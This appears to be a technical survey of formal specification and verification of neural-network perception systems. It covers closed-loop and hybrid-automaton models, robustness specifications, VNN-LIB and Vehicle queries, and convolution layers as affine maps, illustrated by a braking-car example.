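# Formal specification and verification of neural network perception, from convolution layers to hybrid-system models

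## Perception networks, hybrid systems and what a proof about them says

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a LiDAR scan, into an estimate of the world or directly into a control command. Engineers use such networks to find lanes and obstacles on the road, and researchers have built small ones that keep a taxiing aircraft on its runway. Formal verification means trying to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case its model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. A proof about collisions has to model the vehicle, the camera and the passage of time as well as the network.

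### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state s is a short list of numbers, such as position and speed. The camera records an image of the scene, the network turns the image into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the plant moves, which changes the next image. In discrete time the whole loop is one equation:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), g(h(P(s(t)))))

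It reads from the inside out:

- P, the camera, maps a state to an image.
- h, the perception network, maps the image to an estimate.
- g, the controller, maps the estimate to a command.
- f, the dynamics, maps the old state and the command to the next state.

The counter t counts images, not seconds. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) divides the loop into these four parts for a lane-keeping car, whose network estimates the offset from the lane centre and the heading error. Some systems use a single network to map pixels to commands, which merges g and h into one function. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the equation this way.

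An image depends on light, weather and road surface as well as the state, so a fuller version of the loop has P(s(t), e), where e is the environment. Papers model e differently, which changes what their proofs cover. Hsieh and colleagues hold e fixed for a whole run. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, let e take any value in its range at every step, so their proofs also cover light that changes from one frame to the next. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats e as a random draw from an unknown distribution, so safety becomes probabilistic.

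### Hybrid automata

The loop equation gives the state only when the camera takes an image. Between images the vehicle keeps moving, and its software switches abruptly from one behaviour to another. A hybrid system models both the continuous motion and the abrupt switching. Its standard formal version is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes. Each mode has a flow, usually a differential equation for the continuous variables, and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each jump between modes has a guard, the condition under which the jump may happen, and a reset, which sets the values of the variables after the jump.

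The usual first example is a thermostat. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives one with a single variable x, the temperature:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | ẋ = −0.1x | x ≥ 18 | x < 19, to On |
| On | ẋ = 5 − 0.1x | x ≤ 22 | x > 21, to Off |

The heater starts in Off at 20 degrees and the room cools. Below 19 degrees the guard permits the jump to On, and at 18 degrees the invariant forces it. The heater may come on at any temperature in between, so the automaton has infinitely many possible runs, and a proof must hold for all of them. The resets are trivial because neither jump changes the temperature. Henzinger also models a train on a circular track, where a reset changes x, the train's distance from a gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, the jump replaces x = −100 with a value between 1,900 and 4,900, the distance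 left before the train reaches the gate again.

### Specifications and verdicts

A specification defines precisely which outputs are acceptable for each input in a stated set. For a hybrid system, it is often a set of bad states that no run may enter. The reachable set contains every state that the system can get to from a starting state through a finite sequence of flows and jumps. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines a system as safe when its reachable set contains no bad states. The thermostat's reachable temperatures run from 18 to 22 degrees, so it satisfies the specification "never below 17".

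Exact reachable sets are seldom available. The safety question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every hybrid automaton. According to Doyen and colleagues, this is true even for rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies between two constants. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. Suppose a tool returns 17.5 to 23 degrees for the thermostat. This proves that the room never falls below 17 degrees. It doesn't prove that the room never rises above 22.5 degrees, although that is also true, because the computed set includes temperatures above 22.5.

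A method is sound if its positive verdicts are always true of the model analysed. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite yes or no. A tool that computes one over-approximation and stops is sound but not complete, so it needs a third verdict, "unknown". Geng and colleagues divide the set of starting states into cells and label each cell satisfying, violating or unknown. On an emergency-braking benchmark with 10,000 cells, the best earlier method left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. They found that 6,536 cells are safe and 3,464 contain at least one starting state that leads to a violation.

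A safety proof applies only to the model analysed. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved their method sound for a modified version, in which an extra step rounds the state to a grid before the networks run. A verdict of "safe" therefore applies to the rounded system, and they note that the original may still be unsafe. They also proved the method complete, in the sense that if one keeps refining the grid, it eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original.

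### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop verification proves something about the inputs and outputs of the network alone. Closed-loop verification proves something about the network, controller, sensor and plant as they act on one another over time. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, state the two problems as separate formulas. With ξ for the assumption and ψ for the requirement, they come to this:

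- Open loop: for every input y, if ξ(y) holds, then ψ(h(y)) holds.
- Closed loop: if ξ holds for the starting states, then ψ(s(t)) holds for all t ≥ 0.

Only the second formula includes time, and for that reason alone a network can satisfy the first and fail the second. Suppose a network controls the thermostat and always meets its open-loop specification, which is to output On for every temperature below 19 degrees and Off for every temperature above. It runs once per unit of time, starting from 20 degrees. Under the flows in the table, the first four readings are 20, 18.1, 21.1 and 19.1 degrees, and the network outputs Off, On, Off and Off, all correctly. The next reading is 17.3 degrees, which is below the room's limit of 18. The error comes from the interval between readings, which is not part of the open-loop specification.

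The aircraft system that Bak and Tran examined shows the same gap at full scale. It consists of 45 small networks that compress a large table of turn advice, and it is a popular benchmark for verification tools. Most verification work on it concerned open-loop properties, such as that the network must command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight. Their search found collisions within a minute. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is slow and the two collide anyway. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear when the advice turns it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. For encounters with a changing vertical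 separation, batches of 1.5 million simulated runs found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch.

A perception network can fail in the open loop without making the whole system unsafe. A vehicle has inertia, so one wrong estimate among many right ones may do no harm. Hsieh and colleagues give this as a reason to analyze the whole system, since such an analysis can allow for an occasional misclassification. The computation is harder, however, because each step of a closed-loop analysis starts from the over-approximation that the previous step produced, and the approximation error accumulates.

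### A car and a stopped obstacle

A small braking problem illustrates most of the methods. A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. Every 0.1 s, a camera takes an image, from which a convolutional network estimates the distance to the obstacle. Such a network is built from layers that apply the same small array of weights at every position of the image. Once the estimate falls to a threshold D, the car brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops.

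The state consists of the true distance d, the speed v and a record of whether the brake is on. P gives the image at that state, h the estimated distance, and g the decision to brake or not. The dynamics f assume constant acceleration a over each step, so the distance d becomes d − 0.1v − 0.005a and the speed v becomes v + 0.1a, until the car has stopped. Before it brakes, the car covers one metre between images.

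The car's hybrid automaton has three modes. In Cruising, the flow is ḋ = −v and v̇ = 0. In Braking, it is ḋ = −v and v̇ = −5, with the invariant v ≥ 0. In Stopped, nothing moves. Cruising also needs a clock c that runs at rate 1, has the invariant c ≤ 0.1, and resets to zero at each image. The guard from Cruising to Braking is c = 0.1 and h(P(s)) ≤ D. Every part of the model is elementary except the condition h(P(s)) ≤ D.

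The safety property is that d(t) > 0 at every time t ≥ 0, for every starting distance in a stated set. Whether it holds depends on D, the starting set and the network's errors.

Published versions of the problem differ slightly in their requirements. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) require the distance to stay above 5 metres. Geng and colleagues also require the car to stop within a set distance of the vehicle ahead. This condition rules out a car that avoids the collision by stopping too early, which d(t) > 0 alone would allow.

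### Origins

The subject took shape in 2017 and 2018, but the first closed-loop proofs did not involve images. In 2017 Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verified image classifiers in isolation. They defined a region around a single image that a person would label the same way, and searched it exhaustively for a misclassification. In the same year Dreossi and colleagues put a camera and a deep network inside an emergency-braking loop, but they looked for failures and did not expect to prove such a system correct. Closed-loop proofs followed in 2018, for controllers without a camera. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) uses a barrier certificate to verify a path-following vehicle. A barrier certificate is a function with a level set that separates the starting states from the bad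 ones and that no run can cross. Ivanov and colleagues turned the network into a hybrid automaton, so that existing tools could analyse it together with the plant. They called their work the first verification of a closed loop with a neural controller, although the path-following paper had appeared some months earlier.

### Two difficulties

Two difficulties have shaped nearly all the research since. The first is that nobody can define exactly which images show an obstacle. An image classifier is judged against the label a person would give, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such a network has no formal specification in the usual sense. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could define when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Listing the images is not feasible either. Dreossi and colleagues count 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible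 colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits, and no rule picks out the ones that show an obstacle. Researchers doing open-loop verification therefore prove substitute properties, above all local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given image.

The braking property avoids this difficulty because it is stated in metres, not pixels. But it still faces the other difficulty, that no equation gives the image for a given state. Engineers can write down f from physics, g is code and h is a file of weights, but P depends on everything in front of the lens. Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in proving anything mathematically about the sensor, because its inputs and their effect on the image are partly unknown. Even in the small benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the state is two numbers, distance and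 speed, while the colour image has 3,072.

Verifiers can replace P with a camera model, a function from state to image that their tools can analyse. They can also do without images and assume a perception contract, a bound on the perception error that suffices for safety. Either way, the proof relies on the model or the assumed bound in place of P. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues used a small trained image generator instead of the camera and settled over 80 per cent of the starting cells in a braking problem with colour images. They measured how closely the generated images match simulated camera frames, but no theorem connects the generator to a real camera.

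## Stating what a vision network must do, and for which images

An open-loop specification of a perception network has two parts. The input condition picks out a set of images, and the output condition picks out the acceptable answers for them. With f for the network, I for the set of images and O for the set of acceptable outputs, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, write it in one line:

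for all x in I, f(x) is in O

For the braking car, I could be every image of an obstacle 20 metres away, and O every estimate between 19.5 and 20.5 metres. O is easy to write down, but nobody can write down I, so researchers have looked for smaller sets of images that they can define exactly and for which a proof would still be useful.

### Searching for a counterexample

Verification tools search for a counterexample, an image in I whose output lies outside O, without checking the images in I one at a time. The specification is false exactly when such an image exists, so a search that covers all of I and finds none proves that the specification holds. If the search finds one, engineers can inspect it and add it to the training data.

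The safety of a hybrid automaton is undecidable in general, but the smaller question of whether a network meets its specification is often decidable. Many networks consist only of weighted sums and the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide whether such a network meets any given specification that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In practice, computing time limits which specifications can be checked.

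### Local robustness

The most common input set is the neighbourhood of a single image. Let x̄ be an image that the network assigns to class j′. The output y contains one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Local robustness to pixel changes then has these two sets:

- I = all images x with |x[i] − x̄[i]| ≤ ε for every pixel i
- O = all outputs y with y[j′] > y[j] for every other class j

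Each pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. The definition compares the network's output with its output for x̄, not with the correct label. A network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is therefore locally robust around every image, for every ε, but useless. For this reason, Brückner and Lomuscio start only from images that the network classifies correctly. The proof then extends the correct label to the whole neighbourhood, but a person still supplies that label.

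Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, and a typical experiment uses 50 or 100 images. After the braking car has moved another metre, its next image will usually lie outside the neighbourhood of the last one, because the obstacle's edges have moved to other pixels.

Only a constant classifier can be robust around every possible image. If no change of up to ε per pixel ever altered a label, all images would have the same label, because a series of such changes can turn any image into any other. Somebody therefore has to choose where to require robustness, and Bollig's formula accordingly applies to a given set of images, such as the training set.

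### Brightness, position and size

Cameras seldom change each pixel independently. The light changes, or the object appears a little to the left or a little larger. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, define robustness to such changes directly. Let T be a transformation with adjustable parameters d, and let D be the permitted range of d. A network is locally transformationally robust for the image x̄ if

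for all d in D, f(T[d](x̄)) = f(x̄)

Their photometric transformation replaces each pixel value p with μp + ν, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. They also treat two affine transformations, shifting and scaling, which move points of the image but keep straight lines straight. They leave out rotation.

A bound on pixel changes is a poor substitute for this definition. In one example, a brightened digit differs from the original by 17.16 in its most changed pixel, and a copy with random noise added differs by 16.02. Any bound ε large enough to include the brightened digit also includes the noisy one, which should not necessarily keep its label.

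To verify the property, Kouvaros and Lomuscio put the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, then translate everything into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For shifts, the program has one variable for each possible shift, and exactly one equals 1 and the rest equal 0. The program has a solution exactly when some permitted transformation changes the label, so the method is sound and complete for these transformations. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel made the program too large, so they covered these by letting every pixel vary by a further small amount. A counterexample may then be an image that no shift produces.

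They tested a small network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 93 per cent accuracy, using 100 images it had classified correctly. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the solver settled 90 images within the time limit and found the network robust for none of them. For brightness shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 with contrast factors of 0.99 to 1.01, it settled all 100 and found the network robust for two. The paper also reports seven images as robust to enlargement by factors from 2 to 9, but only two for factors from 2 to 7, with three unsettled. Any image robust over the wider range should also be robust over the narrower one, so the two counts cannot both be right for the same images and settings.

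### Why a small rotation is a large pixel change

Rotating an image by one degree (0.0175 radians) about its centre moves a point at distance r from the centre by about 0.0175r. In an image 1000 pixels wide, the midpoint of the left edge is 500 pixels from the centre, so it moves almost nine pixels. A horizontal white road marking there, five pixels thick, ends up entirely on pixels that were black before, and the pixels it has left turn black.

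Those pixels have changed by the full range, from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0. The smallest pixel bound that admits the rotated image is therefore ε = 255, and with that bound the set I contains every possible image. No useful network could satisfy that specification. Yet the rotation has only one parameter, the angle, and a person would hardly notice it.

As with brightness, the solution is to let the parameter vary instead of the pixels. Brightness needs only a multiplication and an addition, which any verifier for neural networks can handle. Rotation is harder to encode because each pixel depends on the angle through sines, cosines and interpolation between neighbouring pixels. According to Brückner and Lomuscio, efficient verification against geometric changes needs special algorithms.

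### Blur as a layer

When a camera shakes, each recorded pixel becomes a mixture of its neighbours. Software imitates this with a kernel, a small array of weights that it slides over the image. The new value of a pixel is the weighted sum of the old values under the kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio let the weights depend on a strength z between 0 and 1. For shake along a 45-degree diagonal, their smallest kernel is

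| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | z/3 |
| 0 | 1 − 2z/3 | 0 |
| z/3 | 0 | 0 |

At z = 0 the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at z = 1 it replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours on the diagonal. Suppose a pixel has value 0.9 and these neighbours have values 0.3 and 0.6. The new value is 0.9(1 − 2z/3) + 0.3z/3 + 0.6z/3 = 0.9 − 0.3z, which falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.6 as the blur increases.

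Every pixel value varies linearly with z in this way, with a slope and starting value that depend only on x̄. A single linear layer can therefore compute the whole blurred image from z. Placing this layer before the original network gives a longer network whose only input is z. An ordinary verifier can analyse this longer network, and the input condition becomes an interval, such as 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.4.

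The number of free parameters in the specification mattered more than the size of the network. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, Brückner and Lomuscio verified 46 of 50 photographs against a weak blur that averages over 3 by 3 pixels, and found counterexamples for the other four. Against the strongest blur, over 9 by 9 pixels, they verified 10 and found counterexamples for 40. None of the ResNet18 queries ran out of time. They also reran an earlier method that lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood, and it verified nothing on any of their four benchmarks.

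The comparison slightly favors the newer method because the earlier one is meant to prove more. A proof by the earlier method would cover every kernel of the given size with weights between 0 and 1, whereas Brückner and Lomuscio need a separate run for each kernel, and a proof for shake at 45 degrees does not extend to 50 degrees. Results can also vary considerably with the direction of shake. On small networks for handwritten digits, with the widest kernel at full strength, they verified 36 of 45 queries at 90 degrees and 13 of 45 at 135 degrees.

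### Error against the true state

A network that estimates a distance has no classes, and its output will change slightly with almost any change in the image. The natural output condition bounds its error against the true value. If the camera recorded x̄ at a true distance d, the condition for the braking network is

|h(x) − d| ≤ δ for all x in I

This condition adds something that local robustness omits, because d is measured outside the network. A constant estimate would satisfy the condition at one distance but fail it at others. The choice of δ depends on the whole system, specifically on how much error the braking manoeuvre can tolerate.

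The input set needs more care for a distance network than for a classifier, because some transformations change the correct answer. The apparent size of a flat obstacle facing the camera is inversely proportional to its distance, so enlarging the image of an obstacle 20 metres away by a factor of 1.25 gives roughly the image of the same obstacle at 16 metres. A classifier should give both images the same label, but a distance network should output about 20 metres for the first and 16 for the second. For enlargement by a factor σ, the condition becomes |h(T[σ](x̄)) − d/σ| ≤ δ. A specification that reused the classifier's condition would reject a good network and accept one whose output does not depend on apparent size.

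### Several keypoints at once

Some perception networks mark keypoints, specific places on an object such as the tip of a wing, and a second algorithm computes the object's position from them. A specification can bound each keypoint's error separately or bound all the errors jointly. Suppose the braking car computed its distance from the height of the obstacle in the image, using one keypoint at the top and one at the bottom. If the height may be wrong by at most two pixels, the joint condition is |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 2, where e₁ and e₂ are the two vertical errors. The separate conditions |e₁| ≤ 1 and |e₂| ≤ 1 guarantee the same bound, but they also rule out harmless errors. If both keypoints move up by five pixels, for example, the height is still exact and the joint condition holds, even though both separate conditions fail.

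Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, measured how much this matters for a network that marks 23 keypoints on a parked airplane. The requirement limits errors in the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. At tolerance α = 1, it allows rotation errors of up to 10 degrees about each axis, and position errors of up to 4 metres along two axes and 20 metres along the third. Smaller values of α reduce these limits proportionally. A linear approximation turns the limits into a joint condition on the 46 keypoint coordinates.

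The network produces one heatmap per keypoint, and the brightest pixel gives the keypoint's location. Luo and Liu compute an over-approximation of the set of heatmaps that the input set can produce, then use a mixed-integer program to search that set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels violate the joint condition. If the search finds none, the network is robust. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", because the network may never produce the heatmaps that the search found.

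The table shows how many cases were verified when one object, such as a person or a vehicle, is added beside the airplane without covering it. The last column counts the cases in which 100 random images from the input set all met the requirement.

| Tolerance α | Joint condition | Separate conditions | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
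| 0.2 | 136 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 190 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |

The joint condition is clearly better, but it works best when the requirement is loosest. At α = 0.1, which still allows an error of 2 metres along one axis, Luo and Liu verified only about a tenth of the cases, although most of the cases passed the random tests. They attribute the gap to the over-approximation. The results were worse when objects covered part of the airplane. With four such objects and α = 0.1, they verified one of 53 cases.

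Their input set also shows that an exact definition can cover the wrong images. The set contains all weighted averages of the original image and its altered versions. This works well for brightness, since the average of a darker and a brighter copy is a copy of intermediate brightness. But the average of an image that contains a van and one that doesn't is an image of a transparent van. The set contains many such images and no image of a solid van in a new position.

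### A learned input condition

Some requirements depend on what an image shows. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint for an autonomous vehicle. They wanted to prove that if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left. The steering condition is a linear inequality on the network's output, but nobody can write the road condition in terms of pixels.

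In 2020 they proposed training a second network, the input property characterizer, to recognise the condition. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the characterizer learns to reproduce the labels. It takes as its input the values in one of the last layers of the original network, rather than the image itself. The verifier then searches for values in that layer for which the characterizer outputs "bends right" and the original network outputs a strong left turn. The proof involves only the last few layers, so the size of the image and of the earlier layers no longer matters.

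The search also needs limits on the values in that layer. If the limits are derived from all possible pixel values, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but these are images that no camera on a road would record, such as ones without texture. Cheng and colleagues instead took the limits from the training images. They added a monitor that raises a warning whenever the running network's values fall outside those limits, and the proof applies only when there is no warning.

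With this method they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such bends, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For other conditions they could not train an accurate characterizer. The one for detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes was about as accurate as a coin toss, probably because the late layers no longer contain information that isn't needed to compute the waypoint.

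The method relies on a trained classifier instead of a written definition. The proof covers every image that the characterizer accepts, and these are exactly the images of a right bend only if the characterizer makes no mistakes. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption perfect generalization. Without it, their guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows the condition and the characterizer misses it.

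That number can be misleading. If 2 per cent of all images show a strong right bend and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is 0.01 and the guarantee is 99 per cent, even though the proof leaves out half of the strong right bends. The characterizer's mistakes are also probably correlated with the waypoint network's, because both read the same layer. If an image of a bend produces the same values in that layer as an image of a straight road, both treat it as straight. The proof therefore omits the images in which the network fails to detect the bend.

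### Streams of detections

All the conditions so far concern one image at a time. Temporal logic can also distinguish an occasional missed detection from a long run of them. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "at every time" and F[0,3] for "now or within the next three images". Bollig's example of a temporal requirement is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls below it again. A requirement for the braking car's camera could be

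G(d ≤ 30 ⇒ F[0,3] detected)

Whenever the obstacle is within 30 metres, the network must detect it in the current image or one of the next three. This permits at most three misses in a row. At 10 m/s, the car covers three metres between the first and the last of four images.

Logics designed for perception can also refer to individual objects. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, for example, has variables for the objects in each frame and can compare the classes and confidences that a detector assigns to them. An engineer can require that a pedestrian reported with high confidence in one image is also reported in the next two. Checking this requirement needs no labels, because it compares the detector's outputs with one another. However, a detector that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies it, a weakness it shares with local robustness.

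Checking such a formula on a recorded drive tests only that drive. A proof would have to cover all the image sequences that can occur, and these depend on how the vehicle moves and what the camera records. A temporal requirement on perception therefore leads towards closed-loop verification.

### What people can still recognise

Every perturbation set has a boundary, such as the largest ε or the strongest blur, and none of the definitions above determines where it should be. A full-strength blur over 9 by 9 pixels can destroy the information that distinguishes one object from another. A counterexample at that strength may be an unrecognisable image, in which case it does not show a fault in the network.

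One principle is that the network must do whatever a person can still do. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that a perception system should ideally give the same label to any two images that people cannot tell apart. Huang and colleagues build the same idea into the region they search around each image, but the user supplies that region, so in practice the user judges which images should get the same label.

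An experiment, rather than the user's guess, could set the upper limit for z. Researchers would show people increasingly blurred images and set the limit at the blur strength where their answers become unreliable. The requirement would then be formal, because a verifier can handle an interval for z, and the experiment would justify it. But the limit would be an average over the people and images in the experiment, and some images become unrecognisable with less blur than others. Human performance may also be the wrong standard for a vehicle that has to brake in fog.

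### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving these conditions to verification tools. Each VNN-LIB file is a text file that describes one search for a counterexample. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a widely used format for trained networks. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB became the language of the annual verification competition, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that it had no formal grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. It also did not define precisely what a query means, and it allowed only one network with one input and one output.

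Version 2.0 followed in December 2025. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists a formal grammar and semantics, explicit number types, and support for hidden layers and several networks. A file can now declare two copies of the same network, which is necessary for comparing two images. A temporal condition over four images would need four copies, together with constraints that link the images so that the solver can't choose four unrelated ones.

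Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. A proof over the real numbers can therefore fail for the network as it runs. The number types in version 2.0 address this problem by requiring whoever writes a query to choose between a floating-point type and the type "real". Roy and colleagues describe choosing "real" as explicit permission for the solver to ignore rounding, at the risk of a wrong answer.

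VNN-LIB is awkward to write by hand, because every pixel needs its own lines. Vehicle is a language for stating the same properties at a higher level. The following specification, in Vehicle's style, requires the braking network to be accurate near one recorded image of 32 by 32 grey pixels:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [32, 32]

@network
distance : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

@dataset
recorded : Image

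@parameter
trueDistance : Real

@parameter
epsilon : Real

nearRecorded : Image -> Bool
nearRecorded x = forall i j .
  recorded ! i ! j - epsilon <= x ! i ! j <= recorded ! i ! j + epsilon

accurate : Image -> Bool
accurate x =
  trueDistance - 0.5 < (distance x) ! 0 and
  (distance x) ! 0 < trueDistance + 0.5

@property
accurateNearby : Bool
accurateNearby = forall x . nearRecorded x => accurate x
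```

The exclamation mark selects an element, and the arrow => means "implies". The network, the recorded image and the parameters come from outside the file, so the same specification works for any labelled image. The last line has the form given at the start of this section: for all x, if the input condition holds, then the output condition holds.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how the compiler translates such a file. It replaces "for all x, the condition holds" by a search for an x that violates it. Here the estimate can be too low or too high, which gives two searches. For a true distance of 20 metres and ε = 0.01, the second looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, apart from the opening line with the version number:

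```
(declare-network distance
  (declare-input X real [32,32])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.31))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.33))
...
(assert (>= Y[0] 20.5))
```

The dots stand for the bounds on the other 1,023 pixels. If the solver proves that no image satisfies all the assertions, the estimate is always below 20.5 metres.

The Vehicle file deliberately uses strict inequalities because the solver's query negates the specification. Negating "less than 20.5" gives "at least 20.5", which solvers accept, whereas negating "at most 20.5" gives the strict inequality "more than 20.5". In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) specified a network that doses an antibiotic. Their solver could not handle strict inequalities in a query, so they had to use them in the specification and split their main safety property into two.

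Vehicle also allows variables that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network, such as the blur strength z. VNN-LIB cannot represent z, because its variables stand only for values in the network. One solution is to put an extra layer in front of the network, as Brückner and Lomuscio do, but then the verified file is no longer the file that runs in the car. Vehicle's compiler can instead express z in terms of the pixels and eliminate it, if it can solve the equations involved. Daggitt and colleagues use the same technique for normalisation, the rescaling of inputs before they enter the network, so that engineers can state bounds in physical units.

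According to its documentation, Vehicle restricts each network to a single input tensor and a single output tensor. The compiler also rejects specifications that nest "for all" and "there exists", because VNN-LIB and the solvers that use it can only search for a single satisfying input. An engineer could not, for example, use Vehicle to require that for every light level there is an exposure setting at which the network finds the obstacle.

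### Does perception have a specification?

If Huang et al. and Bollig are right that nobody can fully specify an image classifier, no proof about the network alone can show that it classifies correctly.

One reply is to accept this and verify partial properties. Bollig lists several that a formula can express, including robustness and the equivalence of a large network and its smaller replacement. The network that always outputs "no obstacle" satisfies both if its replacement does the same, so satisfying such properties is weak evidence that a network is good, though violating them is much stronger evidence that it is bad. For example, if a change in brightness that nobody would notice alters the label, at least one of the two labels must be wrong, and we can know this without defining the classes.

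Another approach is to replace the missing definition with examples, as Cheng and colleagues do with labelled images. This gives the verifier a condition to work with, but whether that condition captures the intended meaning becomes a statistical question that a formal proof cannot answer.

The doubt also applies less to networks that measure than to networks that classify. The distance to an obstacle is a physical quantity that a laser range finder can check without human judgment. "The estimate is within half a metre of the true distance" is a complete output condition for the braking network, although the input set still depends on a model of the camera. The condition also assumes agreement on what counts as an obstacle, because measuring the distance to a plastic bag on the road doesn't determine whether the car should brake for it.

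## The convolution layer as a mathematical object and as running code

The specifications above treat the network as a single function f. In a convolutional network, f is a chain of layers, and verifying it requires an exact definition of what each layer computes. Software libraries define the convolution layer in slightly different ways, and computers add rounding errors that the usual formula leaves out. A proof is useful for the braking car only if it applies to the function that the car's computer evaluates.

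### The formula

A convolution layer takes a stack of equally large grids of numbers, called channels. A colour image has three channels, and the inputs of later layers often have 64 or more. As in the blur example, each output value is the weighted sum of the input values under a kernel. Here training sets the weights, and the layer adds a constant, the bias. Each output channel has its own kernel and bias. With x for the input, y for the output, w for the weights and b for the biases, the formula is

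y[k, i, j] = b[k] + Σ w[k, c, u, v] · x[c, s·i + u − p, s·j + v − p]

The sum runs over all input channels c, kernel rows u and kernel columns v. The output value belongs to channel k, row i and column j, and all indices start at zero. The stride s is the number of pixels the kernel moves between neighbouring outputs. The padding p is the number of rows and columns of zeros added to each side of the input x. If the input is n pixels wide and the kernel is m pixels wide, the output is ⌊(n + 2p − m)/s⌋ + 1 pixels wide.

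Two programs can agree on the weights and still compute different functions, because the formula settles several matters that other definitions settle differently:

- In mathematics, convolution flips the kernel before applying it, but neural-network libraries generally don't. With the kernel (−1, 1), the formula above computes the right pixel minus the left one. The flipped version computes the left minus the right, so every edge in the image changes sign.
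- Padding may consist of zeros or of copies of the border pixels, and a library may add it on all sides or only on some.
- The channel index may come first or last in memory, and the colours may run from red to blue or from blue to red.
- If the stride doesn't divide the width evenly, a library may round the output size up instead of down.

### The matrix

Each output is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant. If we write the input and output as long columns of numbers, the layer therefore has the form y = Wx + b, which makes it an affine map. Take a 3×3 image with one channel, a 2×2 kernel of ones, stride 1, and no padding or bias. Reading the pixels row by row as x₁ to x₉, the first output is x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅, and the whole matrix is

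```
1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1
```

Every row contains the same four weights in different positions, and all other entries are zero. With a kernel of weights w₁ to w₄, the first row would be w₁, w₂, 0, w₃, w₄, 0, 0, 0, 0. (A kernel of ones is a poor test of an implementation, because flipping it changes nothing.)

Any theorem about affine maps therefore applies to convolution layers, but writing out the matrix is rarely practical. For example, a layer with 3×3 kernels, stride 1 and padding 1 might take 64 channels of 56×56 values to 64 channels of the same size. It has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 kernel weights, which take up about 150 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers. Its input and output each contain 200,704 values, so the full matrix has about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries and would take up about 160 gigabytes. Only about 113 million of these entries, or 0.3 per cent,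 correspond to a kernel weight, and the rest are always zero. Software has to exploit this structure, and the several ways of doing so give slightly different results on a computer.

### Pooling and batch normalisation

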